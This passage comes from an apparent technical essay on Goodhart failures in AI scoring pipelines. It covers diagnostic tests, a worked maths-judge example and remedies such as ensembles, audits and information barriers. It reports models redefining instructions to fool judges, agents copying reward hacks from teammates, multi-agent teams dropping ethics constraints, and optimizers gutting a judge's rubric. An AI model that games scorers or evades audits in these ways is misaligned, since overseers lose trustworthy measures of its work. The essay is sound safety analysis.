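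| A retriever scored for relevance and read by another model | Regressional, because relevance is only part of usefulness | More relevant passages often fail to produce better final answers | Inference |
| A prompt optimizer working on a local score | Causal, including interference with the scoring | The gain disappears on fresh cases or with a clean copy of the scorer | Field observation |

At a reranker, the format of the scorer's input can cause an extremal failure. Gui and colleagues had a reward model choose among up to 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. When the model was given both the question and the answers, the correctness of its choices did not decline significantly as the number of answers grew. When it was given only the answers, correctness peaked with four to choose from and was six percentage points lower with 256. The decline mostly disappeared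 when the researchers put a placeholder in the question's usual position. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to have done more harm than the missing information.

Training against a frozen judge can produce tricks that sampling would be unlikely to find. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model learned to redefine the user's instruction as specific requirements that its own answer already met. This could lead a judge comparing two answers to penalize the other one. Such tricks helped the model do well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark.

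The evidence about self-reporting sub-agents is less direct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, notes that a logged summary can differ from what actually ran, so a reward based on the summary can credit work the agent never did. Hu and colleagues tested a similar case in which language models reviewed code before delivery. Most reviewers accepted more tampered code when they could see that it had passed the default evaluator. In another test, orchestrators used past results to assign each task to one of four coding agents. Several more often chose the agent that had learned to tamper than an untampered version of the same model. A causal failure is most likely if the sub-agent learns from the orchestrator's verdicts. Otherwise, its false reports are ordinary mistakes, and the orchestrator's problem is closer to noise.

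A retriever usually cannot write the passages it finds, so it has little chance to pad them. Its score can still favour the wrong ones. Suppose a user asks when a library opens on Sundays. A passage that repeats all the words of the question but gives weekday hours may get a higher relevance score than a timetable with the answer. To check for this, an investigator can use the simulation method of Wu and colleagues to value each passage by the final answers it leads to. If outsiders write the documents and benefit when those documents are retrieved, as on the web, the expected failure becomes adversarial.

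Prompt optimizers can change the most. The field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimizer that was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to human ratings but replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the surrounding software silently recorded a default 3 out of 5 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. The improvement came entirely from the default rating, so this is causal Goodhart. In another case, an optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label. The report has no controlled comparisons, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

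### The order of the tests

The five tests work best in a fixed order, because each one uses evidence from those before it.

| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit | Selected outputs are worth what their scores suggest | Any failure large enough for the audit to detect, at the current pressure |
| 1. Audit | They are worth less | An accurate score, but none of the four mechanisms |
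| 2. Rescore | A clean copy of the scorer gives the recorded scores | Direct changes to the score |
| 2. Rescore | The noise formula predicts a smaller shortfall than the audit found | Ordinary noise as the only cause |
| 3. Pressure sweep | Value keeps rising | An extremal failure that outweighs the gains, up to the highest level tested |
| 3. Pressure sweep | Value rises and then falls | Normally distributed noise as the only cause |
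| 3. Pressure sweep | Value falls from the start | An extremal failure as the only cause |
| 4. Edit | The score changes and the value does not | Random noise as the explanation for that feature's effect |
| 4. Edit | The score does not change | That feature as a cause |
| 5. Patch and retest | Accepted errors stay low through more training | A producer that easily finds a substitute, at that amount of training |
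| 5. Patch and retest | They return in a new form | The patched flaw as the whole problem |

The audit comes first because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the logs cannot replace it. The pressure sweep comes before editing because its winners show which features are worth editing. Patching comes last because it changes the scorer, so earlier measurements no longer describe the system.

Rescoring is the easiest test to get wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3-12B on grade-school mathematics, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. In three of five runs, the judge accepted more answers after one round of training. In one of these, its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 81% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%. A second judge, which had not supplied the reward, accepted 35% of wrong answers before the training and 62% after it.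 An investigator who rescored with that judge could have concluded that the answers had improved. A verifier that first solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, even when its verdicts supplied the reward.

Retesting is necessary because even a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. *HarnessBank* (2026) describes a system in which a language model diagnoses an agent's failures and proposes patches. On one set of tasks, the model attributed the failures to missing knowledge when the agent lacked the ability. The agent failed all 24 attempts before the patch and all 24 after it, so the system rejected the patch.

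### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the designers of the mathematics system have trained the generator against the judge for 300 steps and still keep the highest-scoring of sixteen solutions. The average score of the selected solutions has risen from 85 to 93, but students have started to complain. This interface combines a reranker with a generator trained against a frozen judge, so the designers should expect more than one type of failure.

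1. **Audit.** The teacher marks 100 winners and 100 unselected solutions without seeing their scores. The winners average 67, down from 72.5 before training. The unselected solutions average 60, the same as before training, but the judge now gives them 78. The winners are therefore overrated by 26 points, and 18 of those points are present before any selection.

2. **Rescore.** A clean copy of the judge reproduces the recorded scores, which rules out tampering. A second scorer with independent errors then scores the unselected solutions. The judge's scores have a variance of 72 and their covariance with the second set is 36, so b is 0.5. Keeping the best of sixteen should raise the score by 1.77 × √72, or 15 points, and the mark by half of that. Noise therefore explains 7.5 points of the gap. It also predicts an average mark of 67.5 for the winners, very close to the 67 that the teacher gave.

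3. **Pressure sweep.** The system applies two kinds of pressure, so the designers run two sweeps. With the current generator, marks for the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 are 60, 64, 67 and 62, whereas noise alone predicts 60, 64.4, 67.5 and 70. Something goes wrong between 16 and 64, but it does not affect the system at its present setting. The designers then test saved versions of the generator from steps 0, 100, 200 and 300 without selection. The scores are 60, 67, 73 and 78, and the marks are 60, 64, 63 and 60. Training helped at first, and the later steps undid the gain.

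4. **Edit.** The designers look for features that became more common during training. They find that 95% of solutions now end with a closing check, up from 5%. They add a check in which the numbers simply agree to 100 of the original generator's solutions. The scores rise by 15 points on average and the marks do not change. At its current frequency, the check explains about 14 of the 18 points.

5. **Patch and retest.** The designers make the judge ignore closing checks, and the average score of unselected solutions drops from 78 to about 64. Describing the patch to the saved generator makes no difference to its accepted errors. After another 200 steps of training, however, the average score is back up to 74 while the average mark is still 60. Most solutions now contain a sentence claiming that the method is standard.

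The 26-point gap thus has several parts.

| Part of the gap | Points | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Closing check | 14 | Causal |
| Other overrating before selection | 4 | Unexplained |
| Selection among sixteen solutions | 7.5 | Regressional |
| Remainder | 0.5 | Within sampling error |

The last test also indicates that training is searching for the judge's errors. This is adversarial Goodhart under Gao and colleagues' looser definition, but nothing suggests that the generator has a separate goal. The designers also know that raising n to 64 would probably cause an extremal failure or expose rare, large errors.

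The winners' marks fell from 72.5 to 67 for a separate reason. Unselected solutions are as good on average as they were before training, but they have become more alike. The covariance of 36 implies that the standard deviation of their true quality is now 6, down from 10. With less variation among the solutions, selection adds only 7.5 points, down from 12.5. Patching the judge would not recover the lost marks, though it would make the judge's scores more accurate.

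### Constraints that disappear between agents

Some failures in multi-agent systems look like Goodhart's law but may have a simpler cause. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had the same model do a set of tasks either alone or as a team of agents with different roles. In ten tasks the agents wrote business proposals, and in two they built software. Each task involved a conflict between business results and ethics, and the researchers measured ethics mostly against principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

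Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved better business results than single agents but scored lower on ethics. On the business proposals, the ethics gap was 2.9 points on a seven-point scale, or 2.3 points after the researchers excluded cases where the model refused the task. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent divided the task, and the other agents tended to drop any constraint missing from their sub-task descriptions. Second, agents who raised concerns often had no effect. In the proposal tasks, colleagues ignored emails from these agents and then stopped including them. In the software tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking it against tests of their own.

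One software task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, with misinformation below 5%. In one run, the team's documentation listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but a different agent wrote ranking code that put articles with higher misinformation scores first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

Whether this is a Goodhart failure depends on what the agents were optimizing. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the relationship between a goal and its proxy. The ranking code may just reflect a misunderstanding, since putting the most suspicious articles first would make sense in a tool for moderators. In that case, the agent lost information about the purpose of its work, which can happen without any score failing. But the researchers had also given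 misinformation more views on average, so optimizing for views would favor it. In another run, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the ranking agent approved it. That looks more like extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency, where the measure leaves out something that matters.

An investigator could tell these explanations apart by restoring the missing constraint to the sub-task description without changing the score. If the misinformation disappears, the problem was lost information. If the agents satisfy the new wording and the recommendations are still bad, the problem is the score. With Claude Opus 4.5, business scores on the software tasks rose and ethics scores fell as the number of agents grew from one to eight. This result fits either explanation, because adding agents means both more attempts at a high score and more handovers at which a constraint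 can be lost.

The effect also varies between models. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the business proposals and a hospital task but was as large as before on news recommendation. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn too much from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. No correct solution could pass that test, and the instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

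When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code that marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid considers two explanations: agents take the record as permission to cheat, or they learn from it how to cheat. The evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval matters. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, with no example to copy. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents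 who then saw them still cheated, so seeing how to pass the test may have been enough for those agents.

Each cheat exploits the gap between passing the tests and solving the problem, so it is reward hacking in the ordinary sense. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition less well, because optimization did not cause the relationship between the two to collapse. On these problems, the full set of tests rejected every correct solution before any agent had tried to pass it. The spread of cheats through the shared record is not a fifth mechanism either, because it increases the number of agents that exploit the scorer's flaw without changing the flaw. Vaid's agents had information that made cheating easier, whereas Shen and colleagues' agents lacked information they needed.

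Hu and colleagues derived a condition for this kind of spread. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the previous agent. Let θ be the probability that it produces a passing hack when exactly one of those submissions is a hack, and let u be the probability that it solves the task properly when none is. While hacks are rare, their share of passing submissions is multiplied at each step by approximately

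R = kθ/u.

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, R is about 0.6 and the hacks die out. If harder tasks lower u to 0.3, R rises to about 1.7 and the hacks spread. Honest solutions dilute the hacks, so agents that are safe on easy tasks can be unsafe on hard ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, tampering spread further along some chains of agents on hard tasks, even after the agent that introduced it had left.

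Models differ greatly in how readily they copy, and which ones copy most depends on the setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing one. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of tampering in up to 85% of first attempts, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. A test of one agent working alone would miss most of this. An investigator can detect it by keeping the task and the scorer fixed, varying only what the agent sees of its teammates' work, and comparing the rates of accepted errors.

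## Matching the remedy to the failure

Making a scorer's scores correlate more closely with the goal on ordinary outputs works against noise, but it does very little against an optimizer that can find a rare, badly overrated output. Other common remedies have similar gaps.

### Why better correlation does not stop an exploit

Suppose V has a standard normal distribution and the score is U = V + X, where the noise X is independent of V and has mean 0 and variance 1. One output in 10,000 is an exploit, with a score of 10 and a V of −5. The designers then cut the scorer's noise variance to 0.1, but the exploits remain.

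On random outputs, the correlation between U and V rises from about 0.70 to 0.94. Without the exploits, it would equal 1/√(1 + noise variance) and would rise from 0.71 to 0.95. The exploits are so rare that they lower each figure by only about 0.01.

Under best-of-n, an exploit wins whenever the sample contains one, because ordinary outputs almost never score 10. The chance that n draws contain no exploit is 0.9999^n. In that case the winner is ordinary, and the shrinkage formula applies. If m is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's score averages m√(1 + noise variance), and its V averages m/√(1 + noise variance). The expected V is therefore

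0.9999^n × m/√(1 + noise variance) − 5 × (1 − 0.9999^n).

For n = 100, m is 2.51 and the chance of an exploit is 1.0%. The noisier scorer gives 0.990 × 1.773 − 5 × 0.010, or 1.71, and the better one gives 0.990 × 2.391 − 5 × 0.010, or 2.32. For n = 10,000, m is 3.85 and the chance of an exploit is 63.2%. The noisier scorer then gives 0.368 × 2.72 − 5 × 0.632, or −2.16, and the better one gives 0.368 × 3.67 − 5 × 0.632, or −1.81.

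| Optimization | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected V, noise variance 1 | Expected V, noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 1.0% | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63.2% | −2.16 | −1.81 |
| Training until the producer always finds the exploit | 100% | −5 | −5 |

The improvement adds 0.61 at n = 100, 0.35 at n = 10,000 and nothing after training. With either scorer, V peaks at a few hundred draws.

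The designers could instead leave the noise alone and block nine exploits out of ten. At n = 10,000 that would raise the expected V from −2.16 to 1.99, but the correlation would rise only from 0.701 to 0.706. A team that judged repairs by their correlation on random outputs would therefore choose the wrong repair. Even blocking nine in ten does not help if training continues until the producer always finds one of the remaining exploits.

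### What a high correlation does guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of correlation. A score is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which could be the producer before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy brings the true reward below the base policy's level. In one example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but a policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway move freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

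They prove that the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the producer has moved from the base policy. It grows much faster than KL distance when the producer makes a rare output common. A higher r reduces the penalty for moving but does not remove it.

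In the exploit example, best-of-100 has a χ² of about 49. The theorem then guarantees a gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations with the better scorer, but no gain with the noisier one. A producer that always gives the exploit, which once appeared in one output in 10,000, has a χ² of 9,999, and the bound is far below zero for both scorers.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, chatbot training and a small grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without restraint left the true reward below the base policy's. The chatbot's true reward, supplied by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It reached 16.94 with a χ² penalty, slightly higher than the 16.81 with a KL penalty.

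The insulin results matter more for agents that act over many steps. Penalizing changes in individual doses failed to improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses can eventually lead to very different glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the states that patients reached brought the true reward close to what training on it directly achieved. Limiting how much each step changes therefore may not limit where an agent ends up.

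These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing that strength requires some access to the true reward. The theorem also measures change from the base policy, so it offers little protection if the base policy already exploits the scorer often.

### Which remedies help against which failures

In the table, "better correlation" means better correlation on ordinary outputs. "Causal correction" means either removing a feature's effect from the score or scoring what the feature was supposed to indicate. The critic is the kind used in debate training.

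| Remedy | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging several scorers | Helps: independent errors cancel | Helps only where the scorers fail differently | Does nothing if all of them reward the same useless feature | Helps if a trick fools few of them, does nothing if it fools all |
| Better correlation | Helps: less of a high score is luck | Does nothing reliable: ordinary outputs reveal little about extreme ones | Does nothing if the feature still earns points | Does nothing: rare exploits barely affect the correlation |
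| Limits on pressure | Harms: the system gives up real gains | Helps: outputs stay nearer the range the designers checked | Helps by slowing training, does nothing against a direct instruction to add the feature | Does nothing reliable: the adversary can make exploits common |
| Causal correction | Can harm: the feature may be useful for choosing among ordinary outputs | Does nothing unless that feature takes outputs out of range | Helps: adding the feature no longer pays | Helps until the adversary finds another feature |
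| Secrecy about the scorer | Does nothing: the noise does not depend on what the producer knows | Does nothing: selection pushes just as hard | Helps against deliberate edits, less against training, because rewards reveal the feature | Helps until the adversary learns the scorer's errors, but can harm by hiding flaws from outsiders |
| Adversarial critic | Helps a little: it can catch random misses | Helps only if the critic understands outputs that the scorer misjudges | Helps: it can point out padding and empty claims | Helps if limits keep the critic honest, harms if the critic also deceives the scorer |
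| Audits | Help estimate the shortfall, but leave the noise in place | Help: they locate the level of pressure at which V falls | Help: they show that V did not rise with U | Help if the adversary cannot predict them |

The harm from limiting pressure is easy to overlook. Under the normally distributed noise assumed earlier for the mathematics interface, going from sixteen solutions back to four lowers the expected mark from 72.5 to 67.3. The gap between score and mark still shrinks, so the designers might think the change was an improvement.

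### What several scorers can do

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. In some runs they also mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for their variance.

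With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, V never declined under the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the plain average when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

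Suppose an exploit with a V of −5 scores 10 from three scorers and −5 from the other two. Its average score is 4, which would win nearly every sample of 100, but its lowest is −5. If the exploit works on all five scorers, its average and lowest scores are both 10, and there is no variance to penalize.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that real reward models share errors of this kind. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, making 25 reward models for every task and model size. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarization test, summaries chosen by the more diverse ensemble beat unoptimized ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less diverse ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward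 model.

Five exploits persisted even with the diverse ensembles. The share of chatbot answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training. Models trained for general summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high near cases its members have trouble separating, but too low far from its training data. If so, a variance penalty is weakest where extremal failures occur.

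More recent work has made ensembles cheaper. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on reward models, describes several variants: scoring heads that share one network, small sets of extra parameters for each member, and separately trained models merged into one by averaging their parameters.<br>

Sharing a network saves resources, but the ensemble members then also share any errors the network acquired in pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that designs that route each output to specialized sub-networks generally also slow scoring.

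Adding reward models to an ensemble also has a limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast an average of reward models converges when they all come from one distribution, as with repeated training runs. But this average converges to the distribution's mean, so any error in the mean remains however many models a team trains.

### Why agreement among scorers is weak evidence

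A team might hope to detect shared errors by watching how much its scorers disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this fails. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is independent for each. The error of their average then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among their scores, is

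((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. For four judges with Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1, disagreement is 0.075 and the error variance of their average is 0.925. Swapping the two variances raises disagreement to 0.675 and lowers the error variance of the average to 0.325, so the average of the panel that agrees more has almost three times the error variance.

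No analysis of the judges' scores can reveal c, because the scores would stay the same if an output's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by that amount. Finding c therefore requires outside evidence, as in the similar argument where Moya and colleagues reverse the labels on accepted responses.

That evidence has to be good because, if a stronger judge stands in for V, its random errors can't be distinguished from an error that all the other judges share. Two stand-ins with independent errors would solve this, but Afrin and Shihab found that suitable pairs may be hard to get. The rankings of two judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

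In one of their tests, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. In another, five judges chose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. The panel's choice was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the judges' scores, including taking the lowest or penalizing disagreement, did detectably better than a plain average. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who chose among up to 12,500 samples, because rare exploits matter much less among 32. The generator also solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed small differences.

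A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. These models were answering questions, not scoring outputs, but a panel of judges with the same misconceptions would have the same problem.

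### Remedies that work against each other

Garrabrant has suggested a defence against adversaries that conflicts with the usual advice on extremal failures: choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything of its own. Suppose a system looks for a good plan to reach Mars. An adversary could propose one that also serves a hidden purpose. If the system accepts only the fastest possible plan, it would reject the adversary's, because serving the hidden purpose would take extra time. But the fastest plan might involve acceleration that would kill the passengers. Garrabrant offered this as the only available idea and explicitly not as a good one.

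At the mathematics interface, the equivalent would be to accept the shortest solution whose final answer a program confirms. A supplier could not pad such a solution or hide mistakes in its middle steps. But the shortest solution would be a bare answer, which would teach the student nothing.

Manheim adds another reason for doubt, arguing that a reward is more likely to be exploitable when the reward and the agent pursuing it are simple and their surroundings are complex. Garrabrant's defence depends on the system reaching the optimum. If it stops short, an adversary that understands the simple proxy can exploit the gap between the system's result and the optimum.

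Satisficing has the opposite weakness. A satisficing system accepts a good enough output instead of looking for the highest score. Manheim writes that this can prevent accidental over-optimization but does not defend against agents that exploit the system. For example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 16% of outputs can make an exploit only about six times as common as before, but if a supplier learns the exploit and puts it in one output in ten, the system will choose an exploit 62.5% of the time.

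Reducing noise can also lead a team into a different failure. In the exploit example, if the team cuts the noise, sees the correlation rise to 0.94 and decides it is safe to go from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000, expected V falls from 1.71 before the noise was cut to −1.81 after the move to best-of-10,000. A team should therefore audit a scorer again after any change that makes it look better, before increasing the optimization pressure.

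### Secrecy and information barriers

Hiding the scorer can help a great deal against an adversary. In Zeng and colleagues' terminal-task experiments, attackers without information about the repaired verifiers succeeded far less often than those who had the code.

Secrecy becomes less effective over time, though. Manheim points out that an opponent can learn a model through model stealing. Information leaked through training rewards also accumulates. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, but 300 training steps with 256 responses each supply 76,800 verdicts.

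Keeping secret only which outputs the auditor will check has fewer drawbacks than keeping the whole procedure secret, because the team can still publish its audit rate and criteria and let outsiders look for flaws. If the team draws the outputs at random, a supplier that knows the whole procedure still can't tell which ones are safe to fake.

An information barrier can also protect the scorer from the wrong influences while it is being written. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks for agents that operate computers. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the state the agent leaves behind. One agent, the Generator, writes scripts that create the starting state and an example of the finished state. If it also wrote the scoring program, that program would tend to check for the Generator's procedure instead of the completed task.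 For example, it might look for the formatting style that the script applied to a heading, and reject a heading correctly centred by hand.

A separate agent, the Discriminator, therefore writes the scoring program. It can read the instruction and inspect the starting and finished states, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts or working files. The system accepts a task only if both scripts run, the finished state scores 1, the starting state scores 0 and the scoring program contains no forbidden shortcut, such as awarding points just because a file exists.

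Some information still passes between the two agents. After a failed round, the Discriminator reports the scores and recommends changes, and the Generator revises its scripts, for up to five rounds in total. The Generator could therefore adapt its example to a mistaken scoring program. Both agents also use the same guide to each application, which contains templates for the scripts and the scoring, so an error in the guide could mislead both.

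Two later checks are meant to catch problems the agents miss. A vote among models from different families rejected about 3,100 tasks, and trial runs by a strong agent removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, training on a sample of the tasks raised one model's success rate from 54.5% to 62.1% and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%.

Those gains suggest that the scoring programs were sound enough to train on. It is unclear how much the barrier contributed, because the main experiments include no comparison without it. Wang and colleagues say the barrier reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. The programs also check only the final state, so an agent that deletes a user's files and then recreates them gets the same score as one that edits them properly.

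### Remedies that cover several failures

Several failures can occur at once, and a diagnosis can be incomplete. In the worked diagnosis, 4 of the 18 points of overrating before selection remained unexplained after every test. This is the main argument for remedies that work even when the mechanism is unknown.

Auditing the selected outputs is the best candidate, because it measures V directly and becomes more efficient as exploits do more damage. In the exploit example, a team that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit would have to audit about 30,000 random outputs, compared with 300 selected outputs at best-of-100 and three at best-of-10,000.

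General remedies can also compensate for each other's weaknesses, as cautious ensembles and a small KL penalty did in the reinforcement-learning runs of Coste and colleagues. Neither required anyone to identify the errors first.

Finding errors is easier than removing them. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, restraining training by penalizing large gradients let accepted errors increase, while their projected audit correction reduced the errors and raised correctness. The correction has an advantage because each audit rules out every labelling of the responses that contradicts the auditor's findings.

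If the errors in an audit sample differ from the rest, a correction based on them may make the model worse on the errors nobody audited. Even a perfect audit reveals only the exploits that the producer uses now. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, blocking one exploit led the producer to learn another during training.

General remedies that restrain the optimizer give up gains along with errors. A team that knows only that something is wrong has to reduce the optimization pressure on every feature, including the useful ones, whereas a team that knows closing checks are the problem can make the judge ignore them and keep optimizing everything else. It makes sense to use audits and moderate pressure from the start, and to relax the limits once a specific repair still works after further training.

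Manheim expects any solution for multi-agent systems to combine several approaches and to reduce these failures without eliminating them. Human oversight is one approach, but many systems already act too fast for a person to approve each decision. An auditor can keep up by checking a random sample of outputs afterwards, but those outputs will already have had their effect.

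## Keeping the score valid when components change

A diagnosis applies to one version of the system. In the earlier example, the lesson writer left out lines when it condensed algebra. Suppose that, as a result, its pages average 62 marks for algebraic solutions and 68 for arithmetical ones. A judge trained on these marks learns to score arithmetical solutions higher. The designers then install a better lesson writer, and the averages rise to 74 for algebra and 69 for arithmetic. The solutions and the judge have not changed, but the judge now ranks the two kinds in the wrong order.

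Wu and colleagues describe two effects of changing one component. The same outputs from earlier components can lead to different final results, and later components receive new inputs that may lie outside the range their scorers learned from. Scoring errors accumulate as the system keeps changing.

A score can also become invalid even when no component changes. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term judge drift for when a fixed judge stops agreeing with people, and notes that a change in the cases it scores can be enough to cause this. For example, a judge that the designers checked on arithmetic in September might be scoring mostly geometry by March.

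### How Optimas updates its scorers

Optimas, a framework by Wu and colleagues, gives each component its own scorer, called a local reward function. The aim is local-global alignment, in which a higher local score means a better expected result for the whole system. All the scorers share one language model, but each has its own final layer.

1. Run the system as far as the component in question and save the results so far.
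2. Sample two outputs from that component for the same input, and estimate the value of each from repeated downstream runs. The output with the higher estimate becomes the preferred one in the pair.
3. Train the local scorer to give the preferred output in each pair a higher score.
4. Pick a component at random and optimize it against its local scorer. For a prompt, this means trying a few candidates and keeping the one with the best average score. For a trainable model, it means a small, fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps.
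5. Run the changed system on 20 validation inputs, and accept the change only if the global result improves.
6. After an accepted change, collect a few new pairs from the updated system, mix them with saved older pairs and train the scorers a little further. Then return to step 4.

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, for product recommendation, medical questions, biomedical retrieval, multi-step question answering and code generation. They report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, with individual gains from 1.8% to 22.1%. But for product recommendation and code generation, their results include a stronger alternative than the one used to calculate the reported gain. Against the strongest alternative on every system, Optimas still came first on all five, with an average gain of about 10.6%.

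The local scorers picked the output with the better final result in 77.96% of pairs. GPT-4o, used as a judge with 20 examples, did so in 49.52%, which is no better than guessing. A general-purpose judge may recognise good writing or sound reasoning and still be poor at predicting which output the next component can use.

The acceptance test is weaker than it looks because it uses only 20 inputs. Suppose the old and new versions each succeed on a quarter of inputs, independently of each other. The new version would then beat the old one about 43% of the time, despite being no better. Reusing the same 20 inputs for every decision also risks the winner's curse, so a team with a larger budget should draw new inputs each time.

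### What Optimas leaves open

| Failure | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Averaging several downstream runs makes the labels less noisy | The scorers still misrank about 22% of pairs, and lucky changes can pass the acceptance test |
| Extremal | Small updates and new pairs keep outputs closer to the scorer's range | An update can leave that range before the scorer adapts |
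| Causal | The acceptance test can reject a change that raises only the local score | The pairs come from sampling, so a scorer can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good outputs |
| Adversarial | No step addresses it directly | A supplier that learns the validation inputs can do good work on those alone |

The acceptance test helps when components together push outputs out of range. In the earlier example with an explainer and a checker, a large enough test would accept the explainer, which raises the teacher's mark slightly, and then reject the checker, which would lower the new mark by 16 points. But Optimas changes one component at a time, so it can miss two changes that help only in combination. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it reaches a point where no single change improves the result, but this may not be the best configuration overall.

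The most serious gap is that every step relies on the global measure. In the multi-step question-answering system, that measure was F1, which reflects the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. One local scorer learned to give short outputs higher scores, and the optimized prompt limited their length. Wu and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that the scorer had learned which outputs do well on F1. But if users wanted explanations, the component would now be better aligned with the wrong goal, so the global measure needs an audit too.

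### What repeated retraining should gain

Optimas retrains its scorers as the system changes. Gao and colleagues used their scaling law for reinforcement learning to estimate how much retraining of this kind should help. With one fixed scorer, the gain in V at distance d is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Now suppose a team splits the same distance into k rounds and trains a new scorer for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and gains

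(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up the k rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k.

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, one round gains 4.2, two rounds gain 6.0 and four rounds gain 7.7. Each doubling adds about 1.7 points but takes twice as many extra retrainings as the one before. This pattern can't continue forever, because at sixteen rounds the formula gives 11.2, more than the 10 that V would gain if the β terms were zero. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

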